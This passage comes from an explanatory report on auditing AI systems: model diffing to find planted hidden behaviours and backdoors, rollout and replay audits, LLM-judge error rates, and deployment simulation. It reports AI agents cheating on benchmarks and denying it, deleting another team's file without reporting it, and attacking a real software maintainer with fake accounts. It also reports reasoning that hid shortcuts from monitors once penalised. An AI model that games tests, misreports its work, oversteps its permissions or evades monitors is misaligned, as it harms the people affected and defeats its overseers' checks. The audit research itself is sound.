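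Models from different companies differ a lot, but evaluators more often want to compare a model with its own earlier version. Dedicated Feature Crosscoders performed poorly on this comparison in preliminary experiments. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may change the activations only slightly, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well without representing the change.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore make the difference itself something the network has to reconstruct. If x and y are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, they add the penalty

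|(y − x) − Σ fᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)|²

where the sum includes only features outside the shared set. They also have both models answer the same kinds of prompts, then run each answer through both models, so that the text itself reflects what fine-tuning changed.

They tried this on ten models with planted behaviours. Some had learned false facts about baking or an abortion vote, some had become misaligned after training on bad advice, one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and one played a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold". For each model, they tested the three features with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They found a feature connected to the planted behaviour in all ten models, while the next best crosscoder found one in six.

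Kassem and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0% against 40%, but those figures count misses, where a method found nothing relevant in a model. Their comparison of two identical copies of Llama was a better test for false positives. All the relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature had a meaningful effect when amplified or suppressed. When there was a genuine change, usually only the top candidate of the three mattered and the other two were false leads.

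When the researchers judged whether a feature was relevant, they already knew what they had trained into each model. They also gave a language model some steered responses and the passages that most activated each feature, without telling it what the training was about. It could usually name at least the general subject of the training. It did less well on the model trained to favour cats, which hardly showed that preference unless someone asked about animals.

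The main feature in the models trained on bad advice was already at least partly present in the original model. Adding the feature's direction to the original model made it give misaligned answers too. Fine-tuning had apparently made an existing tendency easier to activate. An evaluator who looks only for features missing from the original model could overlook this kind of change.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

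Training a crosscoder takes a lot of computation, and simpler methods can do surprisingly well. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, just subtract one model's activations from the other's. They run 10,000 random passages through both models and average the difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

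Changes that depend on the passage tend to cancel out in the average, leaving whatever fine-tuning added to every passage, including those unrelated to the training.

The researchers read δ with a technique that turns activations into related words, and they also use δ to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". A model trained on false baking facts started writing about cakes when they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

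They gave these results to an auditor agent, which tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With only five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject or aim for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation differences managed 39%, although it could ask fifty questions. The agent with the differences gave a fairly detailed description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

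Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can make slightly better predictions by always favouring cake-related text. When they removed the constant difference, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training documents, and two of the three they tested did better on unrelated text.

An average like this works well for detecting a change that is always present. It would probably miss a security hole that a coding agent plants for one customer, because random web text would contain nothing about that customer.

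### Differences in token scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only each model's *logits*, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The model turns these into probabilities, so strictly speaking the method compares outputs. But like Goodfire's amplification, it can detect changes far too small to show in a response. If the probability of the word "chocolate" rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, its logit rises by about ln 100, or 4.6, relative to the others, but a reader would still almost never see the word.

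The method works as follows:

1. Run about 1,000 ordinary passages through both models, stopping after 30 tokens.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's, and note the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and rank the tokens by that count.

Kocher and colleagues applied this to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. For at least a third of the beliefs, related words appeared near the top of the list. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong.

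But the researchers made these matches with the list of beliefs in front of them. Someone who saw only "aluminum", "atomic" and "calcium" would probably guess that the training involved chemistry, but would be unlikely to guess the actual belief, that reward models give higher scores to answers with an element's atomic number in brackets. The output is most useful as a list of subjects to ask the model about.

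The results also depend on which passages are used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. So an evaluator should run the comparison on several kinds of text, including code if the system is a coding agent.

### The main direction of the weight change

All the methods so far run text through the models, so they can miss a feature that none of the text activates. The parameters, or *weights*, don't depend on any text. They are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices, and an evaluator with both versions of a model can subtract one version's weights from the other's.

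*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* breaks each matrix of differences into simple parts, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part maps one input direction (v) to one output direction (u), with a strength of σ. The *stable rank*, a standard measure of how much the first part dominates, is the sum of all the σ² divided by the largest σ². With strengths of 10, 3 and 1, it is 110/100, or 1.1.

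The tests used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models built for research on auditing. The models were given 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users, and all had extra training not to confess. Most of the matrices examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, which suggested that the largest part of each matrix might contain the hidden behaviour and the smaller parts the training to deny it.

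To test the idea, the researchers added only the largest part of each change to the original model and asked it 15 general questions about its habits. A second language model read the answers and made ten guesses about the learned behaviour. At least one was right 85% to 98% of the time for models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but only 18% to 38% of the time for models that had learned from example conversations.

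The difference probably arises because the method relies on the model to describe itself. Before the training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the others only 10.5%. Even if the method completely removes the denial, a model that has learned to do something without learning to describe it can confess little. Behaviours that depended on context were also harder to find than obvious ones such as deferring to users.

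It isn't clear that the explanation in terms of separate parts is correct. The setting was also favourable, because the AuditBench models were all fine-tuned with a method that allows only simple changes to each matrix, and each had just one planted behaviour. On the model with 52 false beliefs, using the largest part alone led to no correct guesses, and using the largest two or three parts led to three correct guesses. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, the version of this work at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, also reports results near the baseline for models trained on conversations.

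Weight differences can also be used to monitor a model after release. *Watch the Weights* describes a monitor that checks whether a model's activations line up with the main directions of the weight change. On backdoored models, it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. This could help with triggers that no tester would think of, because the monitor can react when somebody uses one. *LoRAcles* instead trains language models to read a set of weight changes and answer questions about them.

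### Narrow training and broad training

Many of these successes come from models that researchers fine-tuned on a single subject. A real developer trains on many subjects at once, so any unwanted habit is a small part of a much larger change to the model.

Minder and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding unrelated text to the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, where 2 means it identified only the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. In some cases the added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, so part of the fading may reflect a weaker planted belief. Diff Mining did better than activation differences at every mixture tested. However, even the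 most diluted mixture, with two unrelated documents for each one on the subject, was still very different from a commercial model's training data.

The ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder experiment belong to the same narrowly trained types, so the same doubt applies to its perfect result. The comparison of Llama with Qwen avoids this problem because both are real products with broad training, but its targets were large differences between models from different companies. None of these experiments shows that a method can find one small unwanted change among the thousands of intended ones in a new version of a commercial model, as a release audit would require.

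More changes also mean more false leads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning. The sparse methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one, so they may report the rotated feature as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Steering helps rule out features that have no effect, but it isn't conclusive, because adding a direction may affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The most convincing evidence is a successful prediction about how the models behave without steering, for instance that a model with a copyright feature refuses more requests for lyrics than one without it.

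### Use before release

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. The comparison appears in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite it as an example of model diffing used to track how test-aware behaviour emerged.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for artificial or test-like situations became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. With the features suppressed,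 Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

This is a stronger case for internal comparison than most of the planted examples. Models from two stages of training could answer a test equally well while the later one relied more on recognising that it was being tested. The suppression experiment gave some indication of how much this recognition mattered. But suppressing features can also disturb other behaviour, so the increase in misbehaviour is not an exact measure of what the model would do outside a test.

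Anthropic later included a section on unsupervised model diffing in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied Dedicated Feature Crosscoders to its most capable models. The company suggests that comparing successive versions could have caught the change that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, but nobody has run that comparison.

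### What outsiders can do

Most of these methods require the weights of both models, and developers of the most capable commercial systems rarely release those weights. Diff Mining requires less access, but it still needs complete token scores from both versions, and the two must divide text into the same tokens. An auditor who sees only written responses can't use it.

The earlier finding by Kempf and colleagues is encouraging for auditors who can't see inside the system. Their method, in which a language model read the responses, did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder, and usually described the differences at a more useful level. However, they applied the autoencoder to a separate reader model, so the result doesn't show how much auditors lose by not having access to the system's own internals.

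## Auditing what a system did to earn its score

A *rollout audit* examines recorded runs to learn how a system earned its score. Auditors can often do this without access to the model's weights. The audit needs only one system, and it works particularly well for shortcuts that show up in the recordings.

### The steps of an audit

An audit usually has five steps:

1. Choose which runs to examine.
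2. Write down what counts as a violation.
3. Scan the runs with simple rules, an LLM judge or both.
4. Have people label some of the same runs, and compare their labels with the judge's.
5. Recalculate the score.

Auditors who have the resources examine every run. A random sample takes less work and still shows how common violations are. Looking only at successful runs finds working shortcuts faster but misses failed attempts. Agent B, for example, copied in 30 of its 100 runs, and all 30 were among its 50 passes. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models on coding problems in an environment that could not leak the answer, and nearly every model still looked for it. The models searched the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, then the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. None of this could raise a score, so an audit of successful runs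 might have missed most of it. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where training rewards cheating most if the environment allows it.

The result of an audit can depend on how the auditor defines a violation. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) says a model is cheating if it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. B's copying counts under this definition, because the stored history was an oversight. It would not count under a definition that required breaking an explicit instruction. Auditors should choose the definition before they read the runs, or they may fit it to the system they prefer.

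A rule such as "flag any command that prints later changes to the project" takes little compute to apply, but it misses a repair copied in any other way. An LLM judge can recognise variants that nobody listed, but it can also miss misconduct, as one did with the history lookup in the Hodoscope experiment.

People can also be fooled by a model's account of its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with a tempting shortcut and skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating. The model's account sounded so honest that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the difference materially changed what the solution did. People who check a judge therefore need time to read whole runs. They should also label some runs that the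 judge did not flag, because otherwise they can't estimate how much cheating it misses.

Auditors then have to decide how to count tainted passes. B scores 50% if its 30 copied solutions count as passes, 20% if they count as failures, and 29% (20 out of 70) if the auditor drops those tasks. None of these figures measures how many bugs B can repair by itself. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the tasks again, as OpenHands did with Commit0.

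### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 runs, of which 100 contain a violation. The judge flags 90% of the violations and 5% of the honest runs. It therefore flags 90 real violations and 495 honest runs, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

In general, if v is the share of runs with a violation, s the share of violations that the judge flags, and f the share of honest runs that it flags, then

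share of flags that are correct = vs / (vs + (1 − v)f)

The table shows this share for a judge that catches 90% of violations.

| Runs with a violation | Correct flags, if 5% of honest runs are flagged | Correct flags, if 0.5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

False alarms also make it harder to compare two systems with the same score. If one never cheats and the other cheats in 1% of its runs, this judge flags 5% of the first system's runs and 5.85% of the second's. With 1,000 runs from each, chance alone typically produces a difference of about one percentage point, which is larger than the 0.85 points caused by cheating. The judge may also raise more false alarms for one system than the other, for instance if one writes odd but harmless throwaway scripts.

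An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If q is the share of all runs that the judge flags, the estimated share of runs with a violation is

v = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here that formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 1%, which is the true rate. But the auditor has to estimate f from human labels. With 200 honest runs labelled, an estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If f were 4%, the formula would give a violation rate of more than 2%, so the correction is of little use for rare violations unless people label thousands of runs.

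Checking the flagged runs again usually makes more sense. If a second reviewer has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 81 real violations and about 25 honest runs remain flagged, so 77% of the flags are now correct. However, the audit then misses 19 violations instead of 10. Two language models may also well make the same mistakes, and the second check would then remove fewer false alarms.

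### Transcript scanners

Several tools now automate the scanning. Docent (Meng and colleagues, 2025) and Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both use language models to look for patterns in recorded runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes some early uses. One group applied Docent to 21,730 runs from nine models on nine benchmarks and found a bug that leaked data to one of the agents. AISI researchers analysed 6,390 runs and found that one model had used the answer-submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks. A refusal and a failed attempt both score zero, so the pass rate would not have revealed the refusals.

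Mohl and colleagues used Inspect Scout to build scanners for four kinds of flaw in a benchmark:

- the agent can get at the answer or the hidden tests;
- a broken tool makes it fail for reasons unrelated to skill;
- it can pass by guessing;
- the task doesn't specify the form of the answer clearly enough.

They graded each flaw from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear violation that affects whether the agent passes). Few natural runs contained clear violations, so they altered some tasks to create more, but used the altered tasks only to develop the scanners. They then froze the scanners and compared them with human labels on 742 other runs.

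The scanners found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that random manual checks would probably have missed. They missed some problems, and their performance varied a lot with the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the model behind the scanner. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled the test runs. This helped them notice things, but it may also have biased their labels towards the scanners', so the measured agreement between the two could be too high.

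A scan that finds nothing is only as reassuring as the scanner is sensitive. Mohl and colleagues wanted to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. They calculated that this takes about 75 clean runs if people read them and catch 80% of violations, but about 120 if a scanner reads them and catches half. We can get almost the same numbers by finding the smallest n for which

(1 − 0.05 × s)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

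which is 74 for s = 0.8 and 119 for s = 0.5. The calculation treats the runs as independent. Twenty runs of one task are not, because a loophole in that task affects them all.

The largest search so far followed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 runs found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access.

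The company then widened the search to about 481 million runs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million runs to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At this scale, even an excellent judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would leave 9,200 honest runs for people to read. The first search, however, failed because it didn't include the relevant runs, not because the judge was inaccurate.

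### Evidence from outside the transcript

A transcript shows what the agent saw, wrote and did, but it may not show what happened on the computer that ran the test, such as which files the scoring program read or who had changed them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects evidence from the test infrastructure.

BenchShield divides an evaluation into stages, from setting up the task to computing the score and releasing feedback. Before any run, it traces the paths by which an agent could reach protected information or influence the score. During a run, it records each transfer of control or information between stages and sends anything that needs interpretation, with the relevant evidence, to an LLM judge. The judge can label the run but can't change the record. BenchShield then gives one of four verdicts: the run stayed within the rules, the task contained a loophole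 that the agent did not use, the agent broke the rules, or the evidence is insufficient.

One of their examples is a real case like that of agents A and B. An agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same customer or company. In one run it did this from the files provided, and in another it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both runs received the full reward. In a different task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The agent turned off part of the checking in the file it submitted, and the verifier, which ran separately and worked as intended, accepted the result.

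Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 human-labelled runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks. In these, BenchShield distinguished loopholes that an agent used from loopholes that were merely available with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. At least one episode of reward hacking occurred in 69% of the labelled runs, so if the test only required separating hacked runs from honest ones, a detector that called every run hacked would have beaten the transcript reader easily. (The 69% is not an estimate for public runs in general, because the collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately provoked.)

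BenchShield also looks for loopholes before a run. It recovered 77% to 100% of the complete exploit chains, depending on the benchmark, while an earlier scanner called BenchJack recovered 23% to 94%. HarnessAudit, another auditing system, likewise collects evidence from channels the agent cannot alter.

This approach protects the record from tampering, but someone still has to judge what the record means. The agent that downloaded the telecom answers delivered a valid file through the permitted channel, so a reviewer can identify it as a cheat only by judging where the contents came from. Zheng and colleagues examined six standard ways of isolating a test, and none removed the risk that the scoring rule accepts work that doesn't fulfil the task's purpose.

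### How often frontier models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on one set of research tasks but only 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was mainly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. The same model can therefore appear to cheat often or almost never, depending on what the test lets it exploit.

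The problem persists in more capable models. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the agent hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. METR also warns that the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

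Asking models whether they cheated is not much help. In July 2026, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Newer results vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the test 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

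Two systems can have the same cheating rate on one test and different rates on another, so an auditor who relies on a single test may have no reason to look for the difference. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On the set of tempting tasks that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The peralice results are tentative, and part of the gap may come from Fable 5.2 recognising the temptations as tests, which the next section discusses.

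### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human judgment can also catch a problem that no metric covers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

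Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who compared the new version with the old one for OpenAI seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured. OpenAI chose to rely on the encouraging results over the testers' vague complaint, and later called this the wrong decision.

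The training reward seems to have been part of the cause. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users in the comparison test were then asked, in effect, whether they liked the model's answers, and the ratings had already trained the model to give answers that users liked. Their approval was therefore unsurprising, and weaker evidence than it looked.

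OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the scores are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add a trial phase for volunteers, and test for flattery in its evaluations. Testing for flattery is the easiest of these changes, but it helps only with a fault that people already know about. Taking vague complaints seriously could catch a new fault, though it will also delay some harmless updates. The testers' unease would have been a good reason to read a few hundred conversations before deciding, or to run the new model on realistic past conversations, a method called simulated deployment.

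### Replay audits

A recorded run shows what a system did but often not why. In a *replay audit*, the auditor restores the run to an earlier point, changes a fact, and lets the system continue. If the system behaves differently from the original run over repeated attempts, that fact influenced its behaviour.

An auditor could go back to the point just before agent B opens the project's history, add the sentence "Do not consult later changes to this project", and replay the run from there 20 times. If B then writes its own repair every time, it was probably taking the original task literally. If it keeps copying, that explanation is wrong, and the problem is more serious than a badly worded task.

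AISI used this method after an incident in July 2026, when it gave several models a security challenge with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's security team discovered this from unusual data transfers leaving its systems, not from the agents' results. Claude Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

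During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have attacked only because it had concluded that they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing a summary of the run. Harnesses use such summaries to replace records that get too long for the model. The researchers produced one from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

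With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such an instruction in the task itself, where it might affect a model more than it would in a summary full of plans for the attack.

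This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation. If the model had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was fictional, the added facts should have reduced its attacks when they changed its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues call its conduct "motivated reasoning". The model often inferred that the maintainer was simulated from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep one. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid justifications of this sort, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model. All of the mistakes favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

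Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a developer who had asked these models about hypothetical attacks could have formed a much better impression of them than their conduct justified. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but checking this would require details of the training.

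The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays, but that may be less reassuring than it sounds, because its reasoning showed more awareness that the situation might be a test of its alignment. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Good behaviour in a replay is therefore weaker evidence than misbehaviour, because the system may have noticed the simulator.

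### Reliance on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors often depend on it. A command that opens a project's history looks routine, but a note such as "the fix may already be in there" shows that the model was looking for an existing solution. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed in 2025 that a language model can be far better at catching another model's reward hacking when it reads that model's reasoning than when it sees only the actions and outputs.

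This works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over this small run, which was not part of any released model, open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions.

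Suppose these features track the number of shortcuts. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned about 89 and taken 11 silently. At the end there would be 126, about 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts that the model mentioned at all would have fallen by only a tenth. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts.

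The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where it was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to training on an auditor's findings. If developers train a model until the reasoning monitor stops flagging it, they can no longer tell whether they have removed the misconduct or only the mention of it.

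Reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nobody has trained it to look good. In the replays of AISI's incident, the models explicitly considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did consider it, it often convinced itself that the target was simulated. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have let the attack through. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents. A monitor can avoid some of these errors by judging the actions before it reads the explanation.

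Oversight may also get harder as models improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report from AISI, examines how well today's oversight would work on more capable models and how it could fail.

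## Behaviour that is rare or absent during tests

An audit can only find misconduct that happened in the recorded runs. Suppose agent B, one of the two invented coding agents from the first section, plants a security hole once in 100,000 tasks. A sample of 10,000 of its runs then has a 90% chance of containing no security hole, and in that case even a perfect reader could not tell B from A.

### How much a clean record rules out

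The calculation in the previous section, which found how many clean runs rule out a violation rate of 5%, also works in reverse. After n independent clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate p is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table shows what this means for a system that people will use 10 million times.

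| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Incidents still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) | 50 |

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 200,000 therefore takes about four times as many runs as Gupta and colleagues collected for all 38 of their models. The table also assumes that the auditor notices every incident, and if the judge catches only half, every bound doubles.

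The formula also assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, a system could misbehave on every one of them. That would add 100,000 incidents in 10 million uses, however many clean runs the evaluator had collected.

### Replaying past conversations

One way to get a realistic mix of inputs is to reuse real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces *deployment simulation*, which replays past conversations with a model that the company is considering for release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the steps:

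1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use LLM judges to measure how often each known kind occurs, and record the results as predictions.
5. After the release, apply the same judges to real conversations and compare.

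The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing identifying details. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. They fixed the final predictions before looking at data from real use, although they had updated their software after the release. They also made retrospective predictions for earlier models.

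The median error was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, the simulation got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. On the types of forbidden content for which OpenAI also had deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

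It takes far less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average error was no lower. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which matter most when deciding on a release, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

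The simulation's most useful result concerns *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. A user might get the same correct answer either way, so a score for correct answers could fail to reflect the behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues' automated audit found it when they later simulated that release. This was the only new kind of misalignment they identified in the ChatGPT conversations, and it was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence of how well the audit would detect rarer kinds.

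Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfectly faithful environment.

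OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one incident on average and none 37% of the time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also generates just one response per conversation, so it could miss misconduct that develops over several turns.

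### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their commands return. Evaluators can rarely restore everything a past run had access to, and if they let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could do the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model stand in for the tools. They took about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent built on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5. The stand-in could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared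 with 11.6% when the stand-in had none of these resources.

In these simulations, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. An evaluator could compare two agents with equal benchmark scores in the same way. However, a model more capable than the judge might notice signs of the simulation that the judge missed.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't replay a developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had several OpenAI models write new endings to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

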